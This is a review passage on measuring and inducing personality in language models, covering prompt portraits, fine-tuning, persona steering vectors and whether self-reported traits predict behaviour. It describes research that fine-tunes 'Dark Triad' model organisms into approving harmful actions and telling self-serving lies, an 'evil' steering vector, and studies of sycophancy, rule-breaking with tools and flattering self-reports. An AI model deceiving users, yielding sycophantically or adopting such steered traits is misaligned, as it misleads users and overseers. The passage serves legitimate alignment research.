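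To tell whether post-training has changed a model's scores, researchers need to know how much the scores vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which researchers sample the same model twice and measure the difference. Only a larger difference between two versions counts as a change. Researchers also have to test both versions with the same settings, including whether the model reasons before answering. When Kaplan trained a reasoning model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice, its answers to safety questions hardly changed if it reasoned first, but shifted steadily with reasoning switched off.

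## Giving a model a chosen personality

Developers who train a model's character usually aim for a single personality. Researchers have also tried to make personality adjustable, so that the same model can be outgoing for one user and reserved for another. They describe the personality in a prompt, fine-tune the model on examples, or change the model's internal activations while it generates text. Most then check the result with a personality questionnaire.

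### Describing the personality in a prompt

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), who developed the Machine Personality Inventory, made one of the first attempts to give a model a chosen personality in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. They built their prompts in three steps. To make GPT-3.5 extraverted, they started with "You are extraverted" and replaced it with words that psychologists associate with the trait, such as "talkative" and "energetic". They then had GPT-3.5 write a short portrait of a person who fit those words. GPT-3.5 answered the inventory's 120 items with this portrait in its prompt.

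Each portrait raised the score for the trait it described, but it also changed other scores, especially neuroticism:

| Trait in the portrait | Change in that trait | Change in neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +1.04 | −1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.09 | −1.37 |
| Extraversion | +0.58 | −1.54 |
| Agreeableness | +1.42 | −1.41 |

The extraversion portrait lowered neuroticism scores by more than twice as much as it raised extraversion scores. Without a portrait, GPT-3.5 answered items about the same trait very inconsistently, which kept its averages near the middle of the scale. Any flattering portrait may have led it to answer as a generally admirable person.

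Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write short essays about everyday situations, such as waiting for a late friend at a party full of strangers. Fifty people compared these essays with ones written without a portrait. About 90% recognized the extraverted and introverted versions, but only 45% recognized low conscientiousness, which is worse than guessing. There was only one essay for each version, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the method works.

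PersonaLLM, another early experiment, combined the BFI with writing tasks. According to the summary in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (Kao and Volkova, 2026), the models' questionnaire scores matched the assigned profiles, and human readers could recognize the traits in the writing, though less accurately when they knew an AI had written it.

### Setting the level of a trait

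These early prompts mostly made a trait high or low. For finer control, Serapio-García and colleagues expanded Lewis Goldberg's 70 pairs of opposite adjectives describing the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative", to a list of 104 adjectives. They added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each of the five traits. They then combined these 45 trait descriptions with their 50 character descriptions to create 2,250 simulated respondents per model, and had each one answer the IPIP-NEO.

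For 11 of the 12 models, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. A rank correlation shows whether scores rise in the right order, but not by how much. Between the lowest and highest requested levels, the typical score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. Serapio-García and colleagues tried all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits. The scores of Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points on average, but the range of scores shrank considerably in smaller models. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the model had to portray only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it had to portray all five.

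The researchers then checked whether the prompts affected more than questionnaire answers. Four of the larger models wrote social media posts using the same 2,250 descriptions, and a program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. The average correlation between the requested levels and these ratings ranged from .68 to .82, depending on the model. The weakest correlation was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B. When the prompt asked for extremely high neuroticism, common words in that model's posts included "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". Some changes went beyond the requested trait, such as conservative political views in some posts written with extremely low openness.

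Questionnaire scores also correlated with the ratings of the posts, at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire captures a personality that also appears in the model's behavior. But the comparison with people is misleading. The model answered the questionnaire and wrote the posts from the same description, so both would follow it even if the model had no tendencies of its own. The descriptions also ranged from extremely low to extremely high levels of a trait, while most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider range produces higher correlations. The result is good evidence that a model can portray a trait consistently in two tasks.

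### Traits that resist prompting

Models often portray desirable traits better than undesirable ones. Kao and Volkova told six models that they had a high or low level of one trait, then gave them a 50-item IPIP questionnaire 100 times for each setting. GPT-4o mini followed nearly all the instructions, while Claude 3 Haiku often did not:

| Trait | GPT-4o mini, low | GPT-4o mini, high | Claude 3 Haiku, low | Claude 3 Haiku, high |
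|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.00 | 4.76 | 3.83 | 4.59 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.36 | 4.58 |
| Extraversion | 1.15 | 4.93 | 2.19 | 4.32 |
| Agreeableness | 1.21 | 5.00 | 3.39 | 4.77 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 4.98 | 2.07 | 3.86 |

Claude 3 Haiku still scored above the middle of the scale when told to be low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness. In at least 77% of runs, four of the six models would not agree that they insult people, even when told to be low in agreeableness. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* similarly found that prompts had limited success in producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness.

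Some answers that conflict with the scoring key may be reasonable portrayals of the assigned personality, though. When assigned low openness, GPT-4o mini still claimed to be quick to understand things in 98% of runs. The key counts this as a sign of high openness, but a person can be conventional and uninterested in art without being slow.

### Fine-tuning on dialogue

Prompts often borrow statements from personality questionnaires, so it is unsurprising that the model then gets the intended score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tried to avoid this by training models on examples of how people with different traits write. They first trained five models, one for each Big Five trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose trait scores were known. These models then guided another model as it wrote replies in 10,000 invented social situations. Each situation got a high and a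 low version for each trait, making 100,000 short dialogues.

The human evidence in this dataset is indirect because models wrote the dialogues, although people wrote the Facebook posts. To check the method, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize traits in text. It identified the intended trait level in 80% of posts from their specialized models and 59% of those from GPT-4o mini with a prompt. But the classifier had learned from the same Facebook collection as the specialized models, which gave those models an advantage.

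Li and colleagues then used the dialogues to fine-tune two Llama 3 models and concluded that training works better than prompting. On questionnaires, the difference was small. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a simple instruction produced average BFI scores of 5.0 for high traits and 1.6 for low ones, while supervised fine-tuning produced 5.0 and 1.3. With the 8-billion-parameter model, neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO was better on every measure. The fine-tuned models still received a prompt naming the trait and level, so the experiment doesn't show what the training would do without one. Supervised fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in bringing the correlations between traits closer to those found in people.

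### Training for an exact level

BIG5-CHAT labels its dialogues only as high or low. In October 2026, Cho and colleagues presented FATE-5, which is meant to set all five traits at once, each to any level from 0 to 100. A small trained program turns the five target numbers into 64 "soft prompt" tokens, which are lists of numbers placed before the text where an ordinary prompt would have words. The language model's weights stay fixed during this stage.

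The program learns from two kinds of examples. About 46,000 dialogue examples, including Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores, show how someone with a given profile should sound in conversation. Questionnaire items show how that person should answer. Because this training made conversations less natural, Cho and colleagues added a round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the program to favor replies that were both natural and close to the target profile.

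They tested the result on two inventories they had not used for training, the TIPI and the BFI-2. As they raised a trait's target score from 0 to 100, the measured score rose with it, with correlations of .97 to .99 across three models. For random profiles, the typical error was 9 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 29 for always guessing 50.

This is strong evidence of fine control over questionnaire answers, and memorizing the training items can't fully explain it. But the BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI, which was part of the training, so the tests are not fully independent. The method was less precise in conversations between two speakers with different profiles. AI judges picked the speaker with the higher target about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs had similar targets, so even a perfect method might not reach 100%.

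The questionnaire training also seems to have helped in conversation. When Cho and colleagues left it out for Llama 3 8B, the judges' accuracy fell from 75% to 51%, which is almost the same as guessing.

### Fine-tuning on questionnaires alone

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (March 2026), Roshni Lulla and colleagues examined how far the effects of questionnaire training can spread. They first gave 318 people the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas and other tasks. They used these people's answers only for comparison, not for training.

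The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on extreme answers to older questionnaires about the dark traits. The smallest training set had just 36 items. None of these items appear in the Short Dark Triad, but scores on it rose sharply:

| Trained towards | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dark trait | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
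| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular items. A general tendency to agree is also unlikely to explain the results, because half the training answers were "strongly agree" and half were "strongly disagree". But the training was not very specific. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, and training towards Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores more than training towards psychopathy did. The models may have learned to answer as a generally bad person would.

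Models trained on all three traits together also approved of harmful actions in 44% of cases in dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, up from 22% before training. They told somewhat more self-serving lies too, 1.44 out of 3 compared with 1.03.

Lulla and colleagues argue that the models reproduced the separate patterns they had found in people, such as a link between narcissism and lying, but the evidence for this is weaker than for a general change. Their statistical model of narcissism in people predicted new cases no better than the average score did, so there was no reliable human pattern for the models to match. The fine-tuned models also became worse at following instructions and less useful in general, because they had learned to give very short answers.

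### Changing activations inside the model

Prompts and fine-tuning change what a model writes without showing how it represents a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2025, called persona vectors. It uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how to compute a vector:

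1. A language model receives the name and description of a trait and writes pairs of instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Researchers record its activations at one layer and average them over the words of each answer.
4. They subtract the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

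The result is a direction that represents the trait:

*v* = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To strengthen the trait, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activation *h* each time the model produces a token:

new activation = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* (alpha) strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding half of it to an activation of (2, 4) gives (3, 4), which changes only the first number, where the averages differed. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

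Lambert illustrates the effect with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, a model remains mostly helpful but gives slightly less ethical advice. At 2.5, it enthusiastically writes extreme content. Developers can also use these vectors to monitor a model's character.

### Persona vectors for the Big Five

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used this method to build ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits. Another model then rated how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100:

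| Vector | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The dependable vector had little effect because the score was already close to the maximum. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the self-interested vector to safety training. That may be part of the reason, but the carelessness vector worked very well, even though carelessness is also undesirable in an assistant. Perhaps the model rarely gave selfish answers even when instructed to, so the researchers had little contrast from which to compute the vector.

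They also tested combinations of vectors, using BFI items that GPT-4o had rewritten as realistic situations. For nine of the ten vectors, scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength. Combining vectors had less even effects. According to Lambert, adding the inventive and outgoing vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

Feng and colleagues describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning that most point in unrelated directions, so changing one trait should have little effect on the others. But some vectors, for example those for nervous and careless, partly overlap, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as distracted.

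A related method removes connections instead of adding a vector. Lambert describes work by Ye and colleagues, who use a few hundred examples of a persona to estimate which of the model's connections matter most for that persona, then switch off the rest. Like persona vectors, this needs no further training.

### How precise and natural the methods are

Cho and colleagues compared FATE-5 with four other methods. In a small evaluation with Llama 3 8B, 59 people judged which of two speakers showed more of a trait and how natural the conversation sounded. The last column gives the typical error on the questionnaires, out of 100:

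| Method | Correct speaker | Naturalness (0 to 100) | Questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with target numbers | 73% | 74 | 20.7 |
| Persona vectors | 79% | 20 | 28.8 |
| Trained module that adds vectors | 71% | 54 | 28.8 |
| Trained module that adjusts weights | 70% | 66 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 79% | 68 | 10.5 |

In Cho and colleagues' study, persona vectors made traits easy to recognize but conversations much less natural, and on questionnaires they did no better than always guessing 50. This seems to contradict the nearly proportional control that Feng and colleagues report. However, Feng and colleagues mostly changed one or two traits at a time, at the layer where steering worked best, while Cho and colleagues set all five traits together and added the vectors at several middle layers. Cho and colleagues might have gotten better results by choosing the layer and strength more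 carefully.

The questionnaire comparison also favors FATE-5, the only method that included training on answering personality questionnaires. The conversation results are fairer in this respect, and the plain prompt did well in them. Its responses sounded the most natural, and its accuracy was only about five percentage points below that of the best methods, a difference that could easily change in a larger study.

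Steering can make a model's text less fluent. Lambert also cites research suggesting that strengthening the steering vector may eventually weaken the intended effect.

### Side effects on other traits and abilities

Every method can change traits that researchers did not mean to change. Some of this is realistic because the Big Five are also correlated in people, so a good test would compare these changes with human correlations instead of expecting none. Early portraits for GPT-3.5 and fine-tuning on dark traits both seem to have changed how good or bad the models appeared overall. The graded adjectives worked better. When Serapio-García and colleagues changed other traits in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, its typical openness score stayed near 3, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more.

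A chosen personality can also affect abilities. Li and colleagues gave their 70-billion-parameter model two sets of math problems. Without an assigned personality, it scored 59.8 on average. With high neuroticism, its score depended on the method:

| Method | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 29.1 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 62.5 |

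Li and colleagues compare this decline to research linking anxiety with poorer thinking in people. But supervised fine-tuning produced equally high neuroticism scores, so it should have caused a similar decline if neuroticism itself were the cause. The model may instead have portrayed someone too anxious to solve the problems, or the prompt and DPO may have disrupted how it wrote its answers.

### Whether the personality lasts

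There is much less evidence about long conversations. In *Stable Personas*, observers saw assigned characters fade between turns 6 and 18, but the models' self-reports did not show this fading. Kao and Volkova cite another study in which conversation weakened the effect of the original prompt.

A personality created by fine-tuning or steering might last longer than one created by a prompt, because these methods affect every token instead of relying on an instruction that gets further away as the conversation continues. Researchers have not yet tested this well. The dialogues in BIG5-CHAT have a single exchange, the models trained on dark traits answered questionnaires and short scenarios, and the FATE-5 conversations last ten turns. The FATE-5 judges rated each conversation as a whole, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the personality weakened towards the end.

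Even a model's default character can change during a conversation. Lambert describes experiments by Lu and colleagues, who computed vectors for more than 275 characters, such as a teacher and a trickster. The main difference between them was how closely they resembled the model's usual assistant. In conversations with emotionally distressed users, the model's activations gradually became less like the assistant's. The researchers corrected the activations only when this resemblance fell below a set minimum, adding just enough to bring it back to that minimum. This reduced harmful answers with little loss of ability. It might also help to keep a chosen trait stable, but that would need to be tested separately.

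Feng and colleagues instead built a system that chooses new steering strengths before each reply, so that a model playing a friendly food truck owner can sound stressed when the line gets long. A test of whether a personality lasts would have to distinguish such suitable changes from a character that fades.

### Portraying a trait and having one

Successful induction shows that a model can recognize a trait, portray it and fill in a questionnaire accordingly, but not that the same questionnaire measures a trait when the model answers without instructions. An actor could fill in a questionnaire once as a miser and once as a generous person. If the scores differ as expected, the questionnaire can distinguish the two roles, but neither score measures how generous the actor is.

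The results are still relevant to default scores. A model that gives the same answers whether told to be shy or outgoing probably can't use the questionnaire properly, so its default score is hard to interpret. If its answers do change as instructed, that rules out this problem but not others. For example, directional response bias may have little effect on scores for assigned personalities but still account for most of the differences between models' default answers.

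The formula for the bias share, *B* / (*T* + *B*), shows why. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so its variance *B* is 0.09. If assigned trait levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, their variance *T* is 1.44, and bias accounts for 0.09 / 1.53 = 6% of the variation. If the default trait levels of different models have a standard deviation of 0.13 points, *T* is about 0.017, and bias accounts for 84%. The same questionnaire can therefore work well for checking an assigned personality but badly for ranking chatbots.

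*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, contrasts the stable dispositions of people with the "highly steerable" personality of language models. A few words in a prompt can move a score across almost the whole scale, unlike a lasting tendency. Models could still have default tendencies, just as people who play roles still have their own dispositions. But because prompts can change scores so easily, the default score may also describe a role, the helpful assistant that the model learned to portray in post-training.

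Fine-tuning can change how a model answers even when nobody assigns it a character, so it provides somewhat different evidence from prompting. The models trained on dark traits gave different answers to questions about empathy, harm and lying, as well as on the Short Dark Triad. This is better evidence of a general change than a score that follows a prompt, but it doesn't show what the models' scores measured before the training.

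## Whether scores predict what a model does

A model that describes itself as cautious may not act cautiously. Researchers test this by giving the model a questionnaire and a task, then checking whether its scores correlate with its choices.

Even in people, a trait score only weakly predicts any single act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds .20, while the correlation between a stated intention and the intended behavior is about .47. Squaring these correlations shows that the trait rarely accounts for more than 4% of the variation in behavior, while the intention accounts for about 22%. Whether an extravert speaks up at a particular meeting also depends on the topic and who else is there, and such influences cancel out only over many occasions. A model's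 trait scores therefore don't have to predict much to do as well as a person's.

### Trait scores and choices in 12 models

In the behavioral part of *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models the BFI, the questionnaire on self-regulation and four tasks. Six were the small models from their comparison of training stages, and six were larger, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks were adapted from psychology experiments:

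- **Risk-taking.** The model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, and its score shows how strongly it favors one group.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, half of them involving invented names, and rates its confidence. It then sees its own answer and rates its confidence again. This gives two measures, overconfidence and inconsistency.
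- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Switching counts as sycophancy.

Research on people suggests how most of the traits should relate to these measures. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and conscientious people tend to be less overconfident. Han and colleagues tested each link separately in each model. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, more than chance would produce, but only 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

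Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat more often. Counting all links between test scores and behavior, significant or not, 64% ran in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's figure was reliably above the 50% expected by chance, and with 12 models tested, one such result could easily be luck.

Han and colleagues conclude that models' descriptions of themselves differ in a basic way from how they behave. But their test differs importantly from the human research, which got its figure of .20 by comparing different people. Han and colleagues ran each model in 27 slightly different settings, as in their comparison of training stages, and checked whether its behavior changed along with its scores.

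The small changes in a model's scores were probably mostly noise. When Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, later gave the BFI twice in matching settings, the two sets of scores correlated at only .01 to .10, depending on the trait. Fluctuations that don't recur can't predict what a model does in another conversation. The 2025 result is good evidence that a model's behavior doesn't follow small changes in its trait scores, but weak evidence about whether models with generally higher scores behave differently from those with lower scores.

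The tasks also have weaknesses. For example, a model that always answers "yes" would score as independent on the sycophancy task because it never changes its answer.

### Asking about one specific behavior

Broad traits predict single behaviors poorly even in people, so the failure could lie with the Big Five rather than the models. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues added a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. According to this theory, people's intentions guide what they do, and those intentions depend on their attitude to the behavior, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questionnaire's items name the behavior being tested. A Big Five item might be about general caution, while an intention item for the card game reads "I intend to flip cards carefully".

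Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on the same four tasks. For each task, they wrote two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy. In the card game, one policy was to avoid losses and the other to seek gains. Each model answered both versions in all 27 settings, which gave 54 observations per model and task. The researchers then measured how closely the model's behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire.

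In one arrangement, the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. In the other, they were in separate conversations. The table gives the average correlation between answers and behavior:

| Task | Type of question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
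| Risk-taking | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Within the same conversation, the average was .40 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the three tasks that involve voluntary choices. The most predictive Big Five trait on each of these tasks reached only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a behavior in a single model, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of the three were in the wrong direction.

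Kocielnik and colleagues describe the .40 as human-level. The human figure is similar, but it measures whether people with stronger intentions act on them more than people with weaker ones, whereas most of the variation in the experiment came from switching between two policies. On every task except the card game, the observations formed two separate clusters, one for each policy, so a correlation over 54 observations can depend on little more than the difference between the two policies. Results also differed greatly between models, from .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

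### A common cause or an earlier answer

A link between answers and behavior can arise in two ways. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that affects both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the model may stay consistent with answers it has already written in the same conversation. Only a common cause would help predict behavior in a new conversation that doesn't include the questionnaire.

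For sycophancy, the link between scores and behavior came from the questionnaire earlier in the conversation. After a questionnaire about independent judgment, models almost never gave in to the user. After one about deferring when uncertain, they gave in 43% of the time. With no questionnaire in the conversation, they gave in 55% of the time, and models that had just looked independent, including Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, became highly sycophantic. The questionnaire worked much like an instruction, although nothing in it told the model to act on its answers.

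The Big Five questionnaire changed behavior too, although it does not mention any of the tasks. When the questionnaire came earlier in the conversation, models gave in to the user 17% of the time instead of 55%, and they turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Giving a personality test can therefore change the behavior researchers want to predict, even when the scores do not predict it.

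Honesty was the main exception, because most of the link remained in separate conversations. But the average correlation of .53 depended heavily on three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranged from .86 to .97. Seven of the other eight were at .15 or below. One of the checks used on the other tasks also couldn't be used for honesty, because its two policies, giving well-calibrated confidence ratings and keeping them stable, are not opposites. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore treat honesty as only a provisional case of a common cause. Across all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations.

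The link for implicit bias also remained, but it was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes the associations the models have learned.

The negative number has a simpler explanation. Models sorted the words in nearly the same stereotyped way every time, which matches the policy of sorting quickly and intuitively better than the policy of unbiased sorting. The more strongly a model endorses the unbiased policy, the lower its match score, even though its behavior doesn't change. The result is still evidence that models claim to be less biased than they are, but it doesn't show that stronger claims lead to more bias.

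The study also includes a small comparison between models, which is closer to research on people. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected. Models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the prediction from research on people. The other six links between a Big Five trait and a behavior were not significant. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could help users choose between models, but these results give little support for that.

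### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied advice, a more common use of chatbots than card games or word sorting. The team, mostly from Google, started with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 that could describe a way of advising people. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so.

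They then used a language model to turn each statement into situational judgment tests, which are short scenarios with a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 remained. Ten people per scenario chose the action they preferred. The researchers also gave the scenarios to 25 models, 20 times each. The models replied in their own words but had to recommend one action, and another model classified the replies.

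In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once. In scenarios where at least 80% of people agreed, even some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases, and smaller models did so much more often. Where people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, and ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

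To compare this advice with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues had the models rate their agreement with the 155 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They used only scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, since a model that usually recommends caution might still recommend quick action when it is obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within a single model, advice was not reliably more likely to follow the statements the model agreed with more strongly.

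The contrast on impulsiveness is striking but hard to interpret. The midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to recommending an action half the time, and someone can believe in thinking before acting and still favor quick action in many close cases. The scores' failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence because it doesn't depend on either scale's midpoint. But the models gave such similar advice that there was little difference to predict.

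Most models tended to present both options unless told to choose one, so the study measures what they recommend when they have to choose. A model that advises someone to book a trip is also not necessarily impulsive when it carries out a task itself.

### Whether researchers asked the wrong questions

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that questionnaires need to ask about specific behaviors instead of broad traits. Their results from shared conversations support this, but Taubenfeld and colleagues matched each statement closely to its scenarios and still found a weak relationship. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) went further and asked models to predict the exact behavior being measured.

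They used nine behavioral tests on topics such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using software tools. For example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject, and asked the model to estimate these rates. They tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and compared several ways of predicting a model's behavior:

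| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| Its estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| Its estimate for capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

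More specific questions did help. Seeing the test items raised the correlation from .04 to .24. But a model predicted its own behavior no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe a typical AI assistant, which they have learned about from text. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When models had only a description of the situation, their estimates of harmful behavior were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

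Models predicted their own behavior poorly even on the tests of how agents follow rules, where most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. Self-predictions were also poor on the test of which academic subjects a model finds hard, but there models behaved so similarly that there was almost nothing individual to report. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

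*AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to choose their typical behavior on 23 working habits, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. A model's answer matched its most common behavior 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model could achieve that improvement by knowing what AI agents usually do. Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behavior in particular settings, but they argue that this research lacks a comparison with a general prediction about AI assistants.

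The complaint about wrong questions is partly right, because broad traits predict single acts poorly and specific questions can do better. But neither specific questions nor questions written for AI systems have solved the problem. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which used questions written for AI systems, people's ratings rarely confirmed the models' self-descriptions, except on verbosity.

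### Behavior under a persona prompt

The strongest correlations between scores and behavior come from models playing characters, such as the .67 between questionnaire scores and social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues found. There, the prompt shaped both, and that alone can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a prompt sets a trait level *D*, and both the questionnaire score and the behavior equal *D* plus some unrelated noise:

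- score = *D* + noise
- behavior = *D* + other noise

If *D* has a variance of 1 across prompts and each kind of noise has a variance of 0.49, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 0.49) = .67, even though the model in this example has no tendencies of its own. Without the prompt, *D* no longer varies, and the correlation falls to zero. A high correlation across prompts therefore doesn't show that the model's default score predicts its default behavior.

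Persona prompts don't always change behavior either. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and measured the effects on self-reports and sycophancy. The odds that a model had received the agreeable prompt were at least 36 times higher for each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness, but at most 1.4 times higher for the same increase in sycophancy. Prompts for high self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

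The kind of task may explain why the posts changed so much and these choices so little. A model can sound cheerful or anxious in a post, but in the card game it only gives a single number. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), differences between models with high and low assigned traits were clearest in small talk and weaker in negotiation and a survival exercise, where the models had a goal.

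Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions, including a bus driver and a former Olympic discus thrower. These made self-reports more consistent between conversations, with the correlation between repeated openness scores rising from .01 to .61. But no model gained a reliable link between its answers and its behavior in separate conversations, and for honesty the average correlation between answers and behavior fell from .53 to .38.

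A correlation across models without assigned characters would be stronger evidence, because no instruction to play a character could have shaped both the test answers and the behavior. If models that describe themselves as more agreeable also gave in to users more often in separate conversations, the scores would be evidence about the models themselves. Researchers would still have to rule out other factors that could affect both, such as model size.

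With 11 models, a correlation between trait scores and behavior has to exceed about .60 to be statistically significant, and with 25, about .40. Researchers would need about 200 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .20, the upper end of what psychologists usually find in people, and more if many of the models came from the same families. The existing studies are therefore too small to tell whether trait scores predict a model's behavior as well as they predict a person's.

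## Traits as judged by observers

A model's description of itself is a poor guide to what it does, so some researchers ask raters to describe it instead. The raters may be people who have chatted with the model or read its texts, or other language models. Psychologists call such raters informants, and in studies of people they use friends, relatives, colleagues and sometimes strangers.

### Why psychologists use informants

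Informants have seen how someone behaves, and they have less reason than that person to give flattering answers. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined results from 263 samples with about 44,000 people and found that ratings by others predicted grades and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

Outsiders judge a trait best when it shows in behavior and carries little praise or blame. Thoughts and feelings are hard to see, and people try to hide behavior that others would disapprove of. Extraversion is easy to see and fairly neutral, so even strangers tend to agree about it. Connelly and Ones give these average correlations between two strangers who rate the same person:

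| Trait | Correlation between two strangers |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 |
| Openness | .30 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 |
| Agreeableness | .27 |
| Emotional stability | .23 |

According to *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010), people should be better than others at judging their own hard-to-observe traits, such as neuroticism, while others should be better at judging their highly praised traits, such as intellect. If the same holds for chatbots, outside ratings would be most useful for the traits that chatbots are most likely to describe flatteringly in themselves.

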